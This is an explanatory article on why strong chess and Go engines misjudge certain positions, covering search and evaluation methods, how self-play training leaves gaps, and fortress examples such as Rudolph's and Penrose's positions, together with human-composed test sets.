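# Blind spots in chess and Go engines found by human experts before automated adversarial search

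## How game engines judge a position and what counts as a blind spot

A game engine is a program that plays a board game by combining search, which tries out moves and replies, with an evaluation, a number that estimates who is ahead or what the result will be. The best engines for chess and for Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory, are far stronger than any human. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, say it outplays every person even on old or cheap hardware and can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest machines.

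Strong engines still misjudge some positions, and chess players, problem composers and Go players have deliberately sought these out. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues observe in *Diversifying AI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on chess puzzles, that such positions have become rarer, but that humans can solve most of them despite being weaker players overall. Why an engine fails on a position that a person can solve depends on how the engine scores positions.

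### Search and evaluation

The oldest search method is minimax. The engine lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth, which chess programmers count in half-moves (one turn by one side). It evaluates the last position in each sequence and works backward, choosing the best option for itself on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the worst one for it. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to White. After the second, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower value each time, so the first move is worth −1 and the second 0, and White plays the second.

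Chess is much too large for an engine to search every line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, so it has to estimate the value of the positions where its search stops. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and later positions usually have more. According to the Stockfish FAQ, plain minimax can search only eight or perhaps ten half-moves deep, even in a program that evaluates millions of positions per second.

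Chess engines traditionally give the estimate in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), so +2 means an advantage worth roughly two pawns. Stockfish now ties the scale to results, with +1.0 meaning a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.0 meaning an almost certain draw. A score of +3 in a position that nobody can win is therefore a wrong prediction, not just a generous description of the material. Go engines usually report a percentage chance of winning.

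### Stockfish and the AlphaZero family

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches which cannot change the outcome. In the example above, suppose the engine searched White's second move first and found that it secures 0. On reaching the −1 among the replies to the other move, it could drop that move without searching the remaining replies. This shortcut is safe, but Stockfish also relies on guesses when it cuts off unpromising branches, searches some moves less deeply, and extends forcing lines such as checks. The FAQ estimates that version 15.1, at depth 50, considers about 1.5 moves per half-move and discards more than 90% of the legal ones. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found sooner.

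The evaluation at the end of each line has to be fast. Until 2020, Stockfish used a formula that experts had written by hand. The project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the replacement, a small neural network that runs well on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes very little of the network's input, so the engine recomputes only part of the network.

The other design comes from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a single method for chess, Go and shogi. Its large neural network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and a value, which estimates the expected result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In a hundred-game chess match against the Stockfish of the day, AlphaZero lost no games, although it examined 80,000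 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but others rebuilt it. Volunteers trained the Go engine Leela Zero using donated computing time, and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) adapts it to chess (*Road to Perfection*, 2021). Facebook built ELF OpenGo. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020) introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

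Alpha-beta search and AlphaZero's search handle evaluation errors differently. Alpha-beta passes a single number up from the bottom of the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the choice of move. AlphaZero's search averages over all the positions it has visited, and Silver and colleagues expected the network's errors to cancel out over a large enough tree. Errors can cancel out if some evaluations are too high and others too low. But if the network overrates every position of a certain kind, and the search can reach only positions of that kind, both the average and the minimax value are as wrong as the individual evaluations. Searching longer corrects the error only if the search reaches positions that the engine judges correctly.

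The two engines' designs have also become more similar. Stockfish's developers trained the networks of version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, and for version 19, released in 2026, they rescored all their training positions with a strong Lc0 network. Agreement between the engines is therefore weaker evidence that an evaluation is correct than it was when experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand and Lc0 learned its own through self-play.

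### How a low prior keeps a move out of the search

An AlphaZero-type search grows its tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts from the position on the board, follows moves until it reaches a position outside the tree, runs the network there, and adds the resulting value to the running average of every move on the path. At each step it follows the move *a* with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* sets out in this form:

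score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has visited so far after move a. P(a), the prior, is the probability the policy network gives that move. N is the total number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number that went to move a, and c is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks with every visit to the move. When the search stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

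If all moves turn out equally good, visits end up roughly in proportion to the priors, as Wu notes. Out of 800 visits, a move with a prior of 1% would get about eight. It gets fewer still if the first look at it is discouraging. Take a position with only two moves. The obvious one has a steady average of +0.20. The surprising one wins, but the point of it emerges several moves later, so the early visits each return −0.20. Let an unvisited move count as 0, which was AlphaZero's convention, and let c be 1.1. The formula then gives these approximate totals:

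| Prior of the surprising move | Visits spent before its 1st visit | Before its 2nd | Before its 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 86 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 510 | 5,700 | 134,000 |

AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training. At that setting, the search would visit the move with the 1% prior once, rate it as bad, and stop considering it.

While building KataGo, Wu found that good moves that the policy rated low could get a poor first evaluation and then not be searched further. He therefore made the training search give such moves a minimum number of visits. The same problem occurs in play. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe a simple chess ending in which two king moves win and a third only draws. Lc0's policy and its early search both favoured the drawing move, and the search needed 12,000 visits to switch to a winning move.

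### Self-play and the positions it leaves out

The priors and values come from self-play, training in which an engine learns only from games against itself. AlphaZero began with random play and played 44 million training games of chess and 21 million of Go. After each game, training moved the value output closer to the game's result and the policy output closer to the search's distribution of visits. The network could learn about a kind of position only from games that contained that kind or a similar one.

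Some kinds of position hardly ever occur in self-play, because both players are the same engine and avoid what it rates poorly. If a structure arises only after five moves in a row that the engine would each play one time in a hundred, it appears in one game in ten billion. Developers add randomness to the games. KataGo mixes noise into its move priors at a weight of one quarter, and AlphaZero, according to Zahavy and colleagues, picks its first 30 moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited each one. This varies the openings and gives single unusual moves a chance, but it seldom produces a structure that requires many unusual moves and some cooperation from the opponent.

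Self-play can also fail to expose an error that both sides share. If the network wrongly judges a group of Go stones to be safe and, playing as the opponent, never attacks it, the group survives and the result reinforces the mistake. Even without shared errors, training gets little feedback, because a long game yields only one result, which has to be spread over all the positions that led to it.

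### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* covers the full rules, but a few are enough for what follows.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group and are captured together. Players also use "group" more loosely for several such strings that lie close together and support one another. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. A group with only one liberty is in atari, and unless its owner responds, the opponent can fill that liberty and take the stones off the board. Much of the tactical play in Go consists of counting liberties, including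 in the ladder, a zigzag chase in which one side gives atari on every move.

A player may not make a move that leaves their own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures something. This is why eyes matter. An eye is an enclosed empty space inside a group. To capture a group with two separate eyes the opponent would have to fill both, and the first stone into either of them would have no liberties, so the rules forbid it. Such a group is alive and nothing can ever capture it. A group that cannot make two eyes and has living enemy stones all around it is dead, even while it is still on the board. (There are exceptions, such as standoffs in which neither side can afford to attack.)

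A game of Go ends when both players pass. They remove the dead stones and count the score, and White gets some extra points, often 7.5, for moving second. An engine that mistakes a dead group for a living one can therefore be wrong about a large part of the board.

### What counts as a blind spot

Engines make mistakes of many sorts, and most are of no special interest. A blind spot, as the term is used from here on, is a kind of position that meets three conditions:

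- Someone can show the right verdict, and not merely assert it.
- The engine is confidently wrong. Its evaluation comes down on the wrong side and stays there as the search gets longer.
- The error covers a class of positions with a common feature, so that an expert can build new examples. It does not hang on one deep calculation.

A blind spot must be demonstrated because, when a human and a much stronger engine disagree, the human is usually wrong. The engine must also be confident in its judgement, which distinguishes a misjudgement from uncertainty about an unclear position. Finally, the error must apply to a class of positions, because otherwise every combination an engine ever missed would qualify.

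Plaskett's Puzzle fails on the last condition. Gijs van Breukelen composed this chess study in 1970, and it became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it. White, well behind in material, wins by a long series of sacrifices and checks. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tested both kinds of engine on it. At depth 30, Stockfish 14 scored its top choice for White at −2.84, about a 16% chance of winning, and the right move was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes on a laptop processor, it had found the right move and scored it at +3.99.

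Lc0 did worse than Stockfish and had not found the win after searching 60 million positions on a corrected version of the study. The right first move had a prior of 7.4% and got 7.4% of the search, while another move took 92.5%. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Lc0 found the forced mate after searching 5.5 million positions. The win is certain, and both engines gave confident but wrong evaluations for a time, but the difficulty lies in a single line of play about 30 half-moves long. Stockfish found the win by searching deeper and Lc0 by starting one move later, so neither was missing a general rule about chess positions.

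A set of Go endgames does meet the definition. Late in a game, the board can split into regions that no longer affect one another. In *Mathematical Go* (1994), Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe used combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns exact values to such regions, to compose 22 problems in which White wins by half a point. Haque and colleagues modified some of them so that a solver could compute perfect play, generated 126 more positions from the solver's own games, and tested KataGo on the collection. Without search, KataGo's policy network got many wrong. Adding searches of 100 to more than 100,000 positions improved the results only slightly and inconsistently, and many problems stayed unsolved.

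In one of these positions, only one move wins. KataGo's policy gave that move 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. A search of 200,000 positions switched between the three losing moves without ever settling on the winning one, and put the chance of winning at 30–34%, though the true figure is 100%. Confidence is the condition this case meets most narrowly, because an estimate of about a third is only mildly confident that the position is lost. But the estimate is still below 50%, and a long search did not correct it. The solver proves that the position is won, and anyone who knows the theory can compose more problems of the same type.

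### How a weaker player can know better

Playing strength is an average over whole games, so it does not guarantee that an engine judges any given position correctly. Engines are also known to play imperfectly. Haque and colleagues point out that when Go engines play against themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others, whereas with perfect play the same side would win every time. To show that an engine has misjudged a position, a person needs only a better method for that position.

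The most powerful method is a general argument, such as the rule that a group with two eyes is alive. The rule settles the group's fate without reading out any moves, and it holds however long the game goes on. Programs can use such reasoning too. Wu's engine includes a version of Benson's algorithm, which proves that certain areas are safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. In chess the usual example is the fortress, a set-up that the side with less material can hold forever because the opponent has no way in. A search examines continuations one at a time to a limited depth, so it can't show that a fortress holds forever. But people get general arguments wrong. Van Breukelen's original study had a flaw that let Black escape the mate, although White still wins. An engine or a second expert is therefore needed to check for moves that the argument missed.

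Endgame tablebases give the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, computed backwards from the final positions, so they can settle whether an engine has misjudged one. When Haque and colleagues compared Lc0 with these tables, even its strong network made some mistakes with only four pieces on the board. Search removed most of them but not all. Go has no such tables because its board fills up instead of emptying. Exact answers exist only for small boards and special endgames like those Berlekamp and Wolfe studied.

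The remaining method is to play the position out. Under the rules of Go, players who disagree about whether a group is dead continue until one of them is proved right. Haque and colleagues did much the same with 120 endgame positions, all won for White. The exact solver, playing White against KataGo, won all 120. When KataGo played White against the solver, it won 109 and lost 11, though it searched only 100 positions per move. In chess, a side whose evaluation stays strongly positive for fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move gets only a draw.

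If an engine fails to win from a position it scores as winning, the game shows only that this engine could not win it, and a better attacker might. The evidence that the score is wrong is much stronger if a weaker player takes the side the engine scores as lost and beats the engine, because the engine was the stronger player and had the side it scored as winning.

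## Chess fortresses and why engines misjudge them

Human experts show that an engine has misjudged a fortress by proving that the position is a draw. They can't show it by beating the engine from the side it scores as lost, because that side can draw at best. In the clearest cases, the proof takes a few lines, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can check it.

### What makes a position a fortress

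A common list of the usual features of a fortress, from Jesús de la Villa, has four: the attacker has no useful pawn breakthrough, any pawns the attacker has are firmly blocked, the attacking king cannot get in, and the defender always has a harmless move to make. The defender needs a harmless move because chess players may not pass, and a standard way to break a defence is zugzwang, a position in which every available move does damage.

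In *Formal definition of fortresses*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, Steingrimsson quoted this list and asked whether anyone had defined fortresses exactly. The programmer H. G. Muller replied with a working rule for endgame tables: a fortress draw is one that the defender can reach without perpetual check and without winning material by force. This rule sorts positions that a table has already shown to be drawn, so it does not help prove that a new position is a draw.

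For a proof, the definition has to cover a set of positions. A set F of positions, all with the attacker to move, is a fortress if, after any legal move from a position in F, either the game is already drawn or the defender has a reply that draws immediately or leads to another position in F.

The draw follows by induction. Suppose the game starts in F and is still there after n moves by each side. Whatever the attacker plays next, the defender can draw at once or return to F, so the game is drawn or still in F after n + 1 moves. This holds for every n, so the defender always has a reply and is never checkmated. If the game isn't drawn sooner, it eventually reaches fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move and is drawn under the fifty-move rule.

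In a small textbook fortress, White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, but cannot win against a bare king on or next to the corner square a8. The pawn has to promote on a8, which is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it. If Black's king is next to the corner, it can always step in, because White's king cannot stand next to a8 without also standing next to Black's king, which is illegal. If the pawn promotes, Black's king takes the new queen, and a bishop alone cannot give checkmate. If Black's king is on a8, White can never check it, and if it has no legal move, the game is drawn by stalemate.

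A proof that a position is a fortress fails if it overlooks even one attacking move. In a 1959 game against Ferriz, Norman Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight, reached what he took to be a fortress and announced a draw. He argued that a queen cannot mate alone and that Black's king and pawn could not approach to help. Endgame tablebases have since shown that Black could force a win in 19 moves, starting with a queen check that exploits White's undefended rook.

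### A position with every pawn locked

Tablebases cover positions with at most seven pieces, and many fortresses that cause engines trouble have far more. W. E. Rudolph published one of the best known in 1912, as a problem with White to move and draw. White has the king on e2, bishops on c2 and d8, and pawns on a2, b2, c3, d4, e5, f4, g4 and h3. Black has the king on b5, rooks on a6 and b7, a bishop on a5, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, d6, e7, f6, g5 and h4. White is seven points behind on the usual count of five for a rook and three for a bishop.

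White draws by giving away both bishops. The chess.com post by ssancheh, *Stockfish struggles under this beautiful artistic puzzle*, gives the solution, in which White checks with a bishop and then with one pawn after another:

| White's move | Black's reply | Why Black plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bishop to a4, check | King takes a4 | The only other move, to c4, allows a bishop check on b3 that drives the king back to b5 |
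| 2. Pawn to b3, check | King to b5 | Only legal move |
| 3. Pawn to c4, check | King to c6 | Only legal move, because the bishop on d8 guards b6 |
| 4. Pawn to d5, check | King to d7 | Only legal move, because the same bishop guards b6 and c7 |
| 5. Pawn to e6, check | King takes d8 | Moving to c8 instead makes no difference |
| 6. Pawn to f5 | | The last gap is closed |

All sixteen pawns remain, and on every file a white pawn directly faces a black one. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, or 13 points.

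Let F contain every position with the pawns on these squares, Black's other pieces on their own side of the pawn wall, and White's king on the other side, on a square that no black pawn attacks. Each type of black piece has its own reason for being unable to break through:

- A white pawn blocks every black pawn. The black pawns could capture only on squares that White's king avoids.
- On every file and rank, a rook runs into one of Black's own pawns before it can reach a white one.
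- The bishop moves on dark squares and all the white pawns stand on light ones, so it can never attack them. Black's own pawns form an unbroken chain of dark squares that it cannot cross.
- To approach a white pawn, Black's king would have to step onto a4, b5, c6, d7, f7, g6 or h5. White's pawns guard all seven.

Black therefore cannot capture anything, give check or cross the wall. White answers every move by moving the king to another safe square, which keeps the position in F. Black's only try is to put a rook where a white pawn could take it, such as b5 or c6, and hope that White takes it and opens the wall, but White can always decline.

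### Why searching deeper gives the same answer

An engine that counts only material scores Black as 13 points ahead in every position in F, and searching deeper does not change that score. If a search to some depth returns 13 everywhere in F, a search one half-move deeper compares those values and also returns 13. Black could do worse by leaving a rook to be taken, but minimax selects the best-scoring move for Black. This argument uses the same form of induction as the proof of the draw.

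A real evaluation includes more than material, so the score varies a little from position to position, but two extra rooks and a bishop outweigh the other factors. The rule that a position repeated three times is a draw doesn't help the engine much either. By a rough count, the kings, rooks and bishop can stand in 400,000 arrangements inside F, so Black can shuffle for a very long time without repeating one.

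That leaves the fifty-move rule, which makes the game a draw 100 half-moves after White's last pawn move. An engine that searched every line to a depth of 40 half-moves would first reach the draw after 60 half-moves, or 30 pointless moves by each side, and its score could not fall from winning to equal before then.

Reports from people who have tried such positions roughly match what the calculation predicts. According to a post by ssancheh, the engine does not detect the draw in Rudolph's position even after the wall is complete, and its score starts to change only as the fifty-move limit approaches. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same behaviour from Stockfish in another locked position, where White has extra rooks that can move but achieve nothing. It adds that Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions. Neither post includes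 an engine version or search time, so they are weak evidence about any particular release.

Engines also misjudge the moves that lead to a fortress. To save Rudolph's position, White must first give up a bishop. An engine that scores the final position by material calculates that White goes from seven points behind to thirteen, so it ranks almost any other move higher, including those that lose slowly. It would find the right first move only if its search reached a draw at the end of the line or its evaluation scored the fortress as a draw.

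Human players tend to work backward. The Chess Improver's *A Reminder About The Strengths And Limitations Of Chess Engines* explains that engines mostly search forward, whereas a person can work out what the critical position must look like and then look for a way to reach it. In Rudolph's problem, a player who notices that all sixteen pawns are on the board can picture the completed wall and then look for the checks. The same article recommends that the person choose the plan and the engine check the tactics.

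*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) used exhaustive calculation to find the result of perfect play in a version of chess with a five-by-five board. It confirmed large errors of this kind, with Stockfish scoring some completely equal positions as high as +6. The paper reports similar errors on the normal board. Stockfish at that time still used an evaluation written by hand, so the result does not apply to its neural networks.

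### Why a trained network makes a similar error

A value network does not add up points for material, and in principle it could learn that a completely locked position is a draw. Copeland writes in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* (2021) that neural-network engines are less prone to overvalue material than older engines, but still struggle when extra material can't be put to use.

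Training does little to correct a network's misjudgement of fortresses because they are so rare. AlphaZero's training adjusts the value v to reduce the squared error (z − v)², where z is the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose the side with two extra rooks and a bishop wins in every training position except for one in 100,000, which is a fortress. A network that always predicts a win has a squared error of 1 on the fortress and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.00001. Learning to recognise the fortress would remove only this tiny error, while a small improvement on common positions would reduce the average error far more.

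Fortresses are also hard for a network to learn to recognize. In Rudolph's position the draw depends on the whole wall, and one open file could turn it into a loss. Most other features, such as the number of rooks, the safety of Black's king and the passivity of White's, suggest a win for Black. A network that has learned how much these features usually matter will judge that Black is winning.

Averaging evaluations over many positions does not correct the misjudgment, because once the wall is closed, every position the search can visit before the fifty-move limit belongs to the same fortress, unless White voluntarily opens the wall. Stockfish's recent networks could inherit the error too, since they learned from positions that Lc0 had scored.

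Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the gap in the training games caused these misjudgments. They trained a smaller-scale version of AlphaZero and tested it on 53 positions with known verdicts, made up of fortresses, other blocked positions and variations on a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. With a million visits per position, it got 3.64% right. They then trained it again, starting half of its self-play games from these positions and a second set of puzzles, without supplying any answers. This time it got 96.23% right. The network could therefore represent the correct verdicts, but ordinary self-play had not taught them.

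AlphaZero's network receives the fifty-move count as part of its input. The score rose to 100% when the researchers added training positions in which the count already stood at 20, 40, 60 or 80 half-moves, along with other aids to exploration. A game that starts at 80 has at most 20 half-moves left unless someone captures or moves a pawn, so the draw is close enough for the search to find and the network to learn from.

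These scores come from positions the network had trained on, so they do not show that it had learned a general rule for fortresses.

### Detecting a fortress from a flat score

An engine score that stays the same as the search deepens can warn a person that the position may be a fortress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) turned this into a method that compares the engine's scores at increasing search depths. In a won position, the score should climb because deeper searches get closer to the win and find further gains. In a fortress, it should level off, however high it is, and several different moves should get nearly identical scores because none of them makes progress.

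Guid and Bratko's main example is a game that Arshak Petrosian played against László Hazai in 1970. Petrosian, with White, had a winning position and could have brought his king and knight round to win Black's pawn on a5. Hazai had no good defence, so he put his queen where the knight could take it, and Petrosian took it. Black recaptured with a pawn and a few moves later had closed the board with pawns, leaving White with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. According to Guid and Bratko, the leading programs of 2012 all took the queen as well.

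Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, scored the closed position between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favor at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. In a simpler fortress, the scores of Rybka's five best moves were practically the same from depth 9 onward.

For a wider test, Guid and Bratko took twelve positions that the trainer Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses in his endgame manual. They ran Rybka and a second leading engine, Houdini 1.5a, on each, again from depth 2 to depth 20. In all twelve, both engines' scores stayed nearly constant beyond some depth. Houdini's varied slightly, but much less than scores normally do in won positions. Both engines had misjudged the fortresses, and searching deeper did not correct their scores.

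The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence that the method can detect fortresses than it seems, because the test contained only fortresses. The test shows that fortresses produce flat scores, but not how often other positions do. The paper also describes two cases in which a flat score did not mean a draw.

King and rook against king is always a win apart from a few special positions. Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated program of 2006, gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92, when it searched at least four half-moves deep but not far enough to reach checkmate. It therefore couldn't distinguish good moves from pointless ones, and it played aimlessly. Guid and Bratko had it play 100 games from positions with a forced mate in 16 moves. When it searched ten half-moves deep, it failed to win 19 of them within the fifty-move limit. When it searched only two half-moves deep,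 where the scores still varied, it won every game from randomly chosen positions.

The other case is a position from Dvoretsky's manual that looks like a fortress but is not. White has three pawns left and wins by sacrificing two of them, starting with a pawn move to g4. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves stayed flat as it searched deeper, and under its normal settings it did not recommend g4 even at depth 30. It missed the move because, to save time, it does not calculate exact scores for moves that look inferior. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate exact scores for every legal move, the score for g4 rose steadily from depth 2 to depth 10, and g4 became the engine's first choice at depth 17.

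A flat score therefore means that this engine is making no progress with this search. To tell a fortress from a missed breakthrough, Guid and Bratko suggest scoring every legal move and looking for one whose score keeps rising, even if it starts low. In their example, searching to depth 12 this way took under ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. They recommend the method to chess composers and to correspondence players, who may use engines and have plenty of time.

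### Adding pieces that cannot help

Rybka and Houdini predate the generation of engines that use neural networks. Hedinn Steingrimsson, who had asked the forum for a formal definition, published a benchmark in 2021 that used fortresses to test Leela Chess Zero. Zahavy and colleagues included six of its positions, among them Rudolph's, in one of their puzzle sets. In each position, the defender has to find the right way into a fortress, and the engine gets credit only if every move is correct.

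Asking an engine for the move that sets up a fortress is a clearer test than asking it for a move once the fortress is complete. When Rudolph's wall is closed, any safe king move draws, and even an engine that evaluates the position as hopelessly lost will play one. Before the wall is closed, White has to sacrifice a bishop, which looks terrible on material. An engine can still find the sacrifice for a wrong reason, but it is less likely to do so by accident.

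Another of the six shows that a defender may have to let the opponent gain a queen. White has a bishop, a knight and two pawns, and cannot stop Black's pawn on h3 from promoting. While it advances, White plays a pawn to f6 and brings the bishop to h6, leaving g7 free for the white king. Black then has a queen and a bishop against a bishop and a knight, but can neither stop the king from reaching g7 nor drive it out. The position after Black promotes is also among the 53 that Zahavy and colleagues used to test engines' verdicts, so this defence tests both whether an engine finds the moves and whether it judges the result correctly.

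Steingrimsson also varied positions by adding or removing pieces, a technique that Zahavy and colleagues adopted. An extra bishop normally improves a player's chances, but in some fortresses it changes nothing because the defence works against any number of pieces of that type. Comparing variants that differ only in the number of these pieces shows whether an engine's evaluation depends on the position's structure or on the material.

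One set of three positions that the DeepMind researchers composed illustrates this. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7, all on dark squares and all blocked by white pawns. Black draws by moving the king between f8 and e7. White has one light-squared bishop in the first position, four in the second and nine in the third, which is more than a legal game with this many white pawns could produce. These bishops can never attack the black pawns, and if they take away all of the king's squares, the result is stalemate, which is also a draw. The same argument applies to all three positions, but White's material lead grows by 24 points from the first to the third.

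Extra pieces also add legal moves at every turn without adding any useful ones, so an engine that relies on calculation has more lines to search, all ending in the same fortress. A person who understands why one light-squared bishop cannot get through does not need to calculate those lines.

Zahavy and colleagues ran several engines on the full set of 53 verdicts. The search times and results for the two main designs were these:

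| Engine | Shorter search | Correct | Longer search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42% | 20 minutes | 57% |
| AlphaZero, fully trained | 1 million visits | 41% | 100 million visits | 45% |

Forty-six of the 53 positions are draws. A program that called every position a draw would have got 87% right, far more than either engine. The engines' errors were therefore mostly drawn positions that they scored as won for one side. Ten times as much thinking time helped Stockfish, so a longer search can solve some of these positions, but a hundred times as many visits raised AlphaZero's score by only about four percentage points. The set contains few wins and losses, so it provides little evidence about the opposite mistake of calling a position a fortress when the attacker can break in.

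Both designs have grown stronger since. *Chessformer* (2026) gives Leela a network based on the transformer, the design behind large language models, to replace its older convolutional one. Over 2,000 games at three time controls, the new network raised Leela's rating by more than 100 Elo points, over twice the gain from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17. Leela versions with such networks also beat Stockfish in several online engine tournaments. Those results come from whole games, in which few positions depend on a fortress, so Leela could have gained 100 points with or without judging fortresses better. Testing this requires positions like Rudolph's, with the engine version and search time recorded.

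## Chess problems composed to defeat engines

Rudolph composed his problem long before chess programs existed. Since then, players and programmers have composed and collected positions to make engines fail. Some of these positions expose an error in the engine's evaluation, as Rudolph's does, while others only need a longer search than the engine has time for. Most collections include both kinds.

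### The horizon effect

In 1973 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, described a typical failure of limited search that he called the horizon effect. A program that searches to a fixed depth does not evaluate anything beyond it. If the program is about to lose a piece, it may choose a move that delays the loss past that depth, even though the delay loses more material and does not save the piece.

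Suppose a program searches six half-moves deep, and the opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the sixth. The search returns −3. But if the program first pushes a pawn that the opponent has to take, the bishop falls on the eighth half-move instead, and the search returns −1 for the pawn alone. So the program gives up the pawn. On the program's next turn, the bishop is again due to fall on the sixth half-move, so the program gives up a second pawn. Once it has no more pawns to push, it loses the bishop too and is five points down instead of three.

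A search of eight half-moves would show that the first pawn sacrifice achieves nothing, but two sacrifices in a row would still hide the loss. Delaying moves eventually run out, so a deep enough search always corrects this kind of mistake.

Copeland gives two examples from top-level chess. In 1997 Garry Kasparov resigned a game against IBM's Deep Blue when he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. Neither he nor the machine had found it. In 2004 Vladimir Kramnik relied on an engine's evaluation that an opening line won for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, ran an engine for longer and found that his own mating attack came first. Modern engines immediately evaluate both positions correctly.

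Composers can still make the decisive event happen more moves later. In one of Copeland's positions, White threatens a checkmate that Black can delay with many pointless moves but cannot stop. A person can see that none of the delays matters, while an engine has to search through them. In a fortress, by contrast, a longer search finds nothing new until the fifty-move rule takes effect.

### Public collections of hard positions

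Copeland sorts his positions into ten types, including closed positions, fortresses, trapped pieces and zugzwang. He counts a position as badly understood if a strong player quickly grasps the idea but an engine has to search very deeply for it. The list therefore includes positions that an engine solves after ten minutes as well as ones it misjudges. One entry comes from Alexei Shirov's 1998 game against Veselin Topalov, in which Shirov put his bishop on h3, where a pawn could take it, to gain time for his king. Copeland wrote in 2021 that almost any titled player would recognise the move but that engines would "remain baffled".

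Many of his positions come from two collections on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. Vincent Lejeune compiled one, Hard TalkChess 2020, which had 213 positions, each with one best move. In *Hard-Talkchess-2020 set, final release*, Lejeune (2020) reported that with 30 minutes per position on a single processor core, Stockfish 7 solved 76, Stockfish 9 solved 130 and Stockfish 11 solved 141. In the same forum discussion, Dann Corbit reported that Bluefish, an engine derived from Stockfish, solved 177 positions in one minute each and 191 in five, running on 32 threads. One position in the set has the same solution as Shirov's game, a bishop move from f5 to h3, and Bluefish found it in a second.

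Scores on such sets are also less precise than they look. Bluefish solved at least three positions in the one-minute run that it failed to solve in the five-minute run, because an engine running on many threads does not search in exactly the same order each time. In *Questionable positions in the Hard-Talkchess-2020 set*, Lejeune collected about a dozen positions that forum members had disputed. In one, engines sometimes chose the listed move by luck, especially in short searches. He removed another after a newer engine's analysis cast doubt on its solution. By June 2021 the set was down to 114 positions. The best engines solved 89 of them, and Stockfish solved 77 to 79.

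Karger (2025) presented a newer, harder collection of 160 positions in *CCET*. The best entry by mid-June 2025 solved 86 (54%), with three minutes per position on 64 threads. About half of the positions are endings that tablebases answer immediately, so the rules forbid tablebases. One participant who used them anyway scored 100 with one second per position. Another forum member, Peter Martan, ran Stockfish twice on those endings without tablebases. It solved 18 in one run and 19 in the other, and roughly a third of the positions solved in each run were not solved in the other.

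### Penrose's position

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position and asked the public to solve it. Its founder, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, has long argued that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that the institute had designed the position to be unsolvable for computers but fairly easy for people, and hoped to learn how people solve it.

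White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has the king on a6, queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, b6 and a7. Black is 29 points ahead in material, but White is to move and can draw.

A person can work this out by looking at which black pieces can move. The queen and both rooks have no free square next to them. White's pawns or Black's own pieces block all the black pawns. The king's only empty neighbouring square is b7, which the pawn on c6 guards. Only the three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares. White's four pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them or check a king on a light square.

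White draws by moving the king diagonally from one light square to another. Black attacks none of the light squares on the open part of the board and has no piece that can reach one, so White always has such a move. In the starting position, White's only other legal moves are three pawn moves, which all lose. Two capture a rook and open the position, and the third, to c7, gives up control of b7 and lets Black's king out.

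Engines gave Black an enormous advantage. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports an advantage of 31.72 pawns from Fritz 13, an engine then several years old, and 24.91 from Houdini 5 at a depth of 34 half-moves. Doggers found that Stockfish 8 still evaluated Black as 28 pawns ahead after five minutes.

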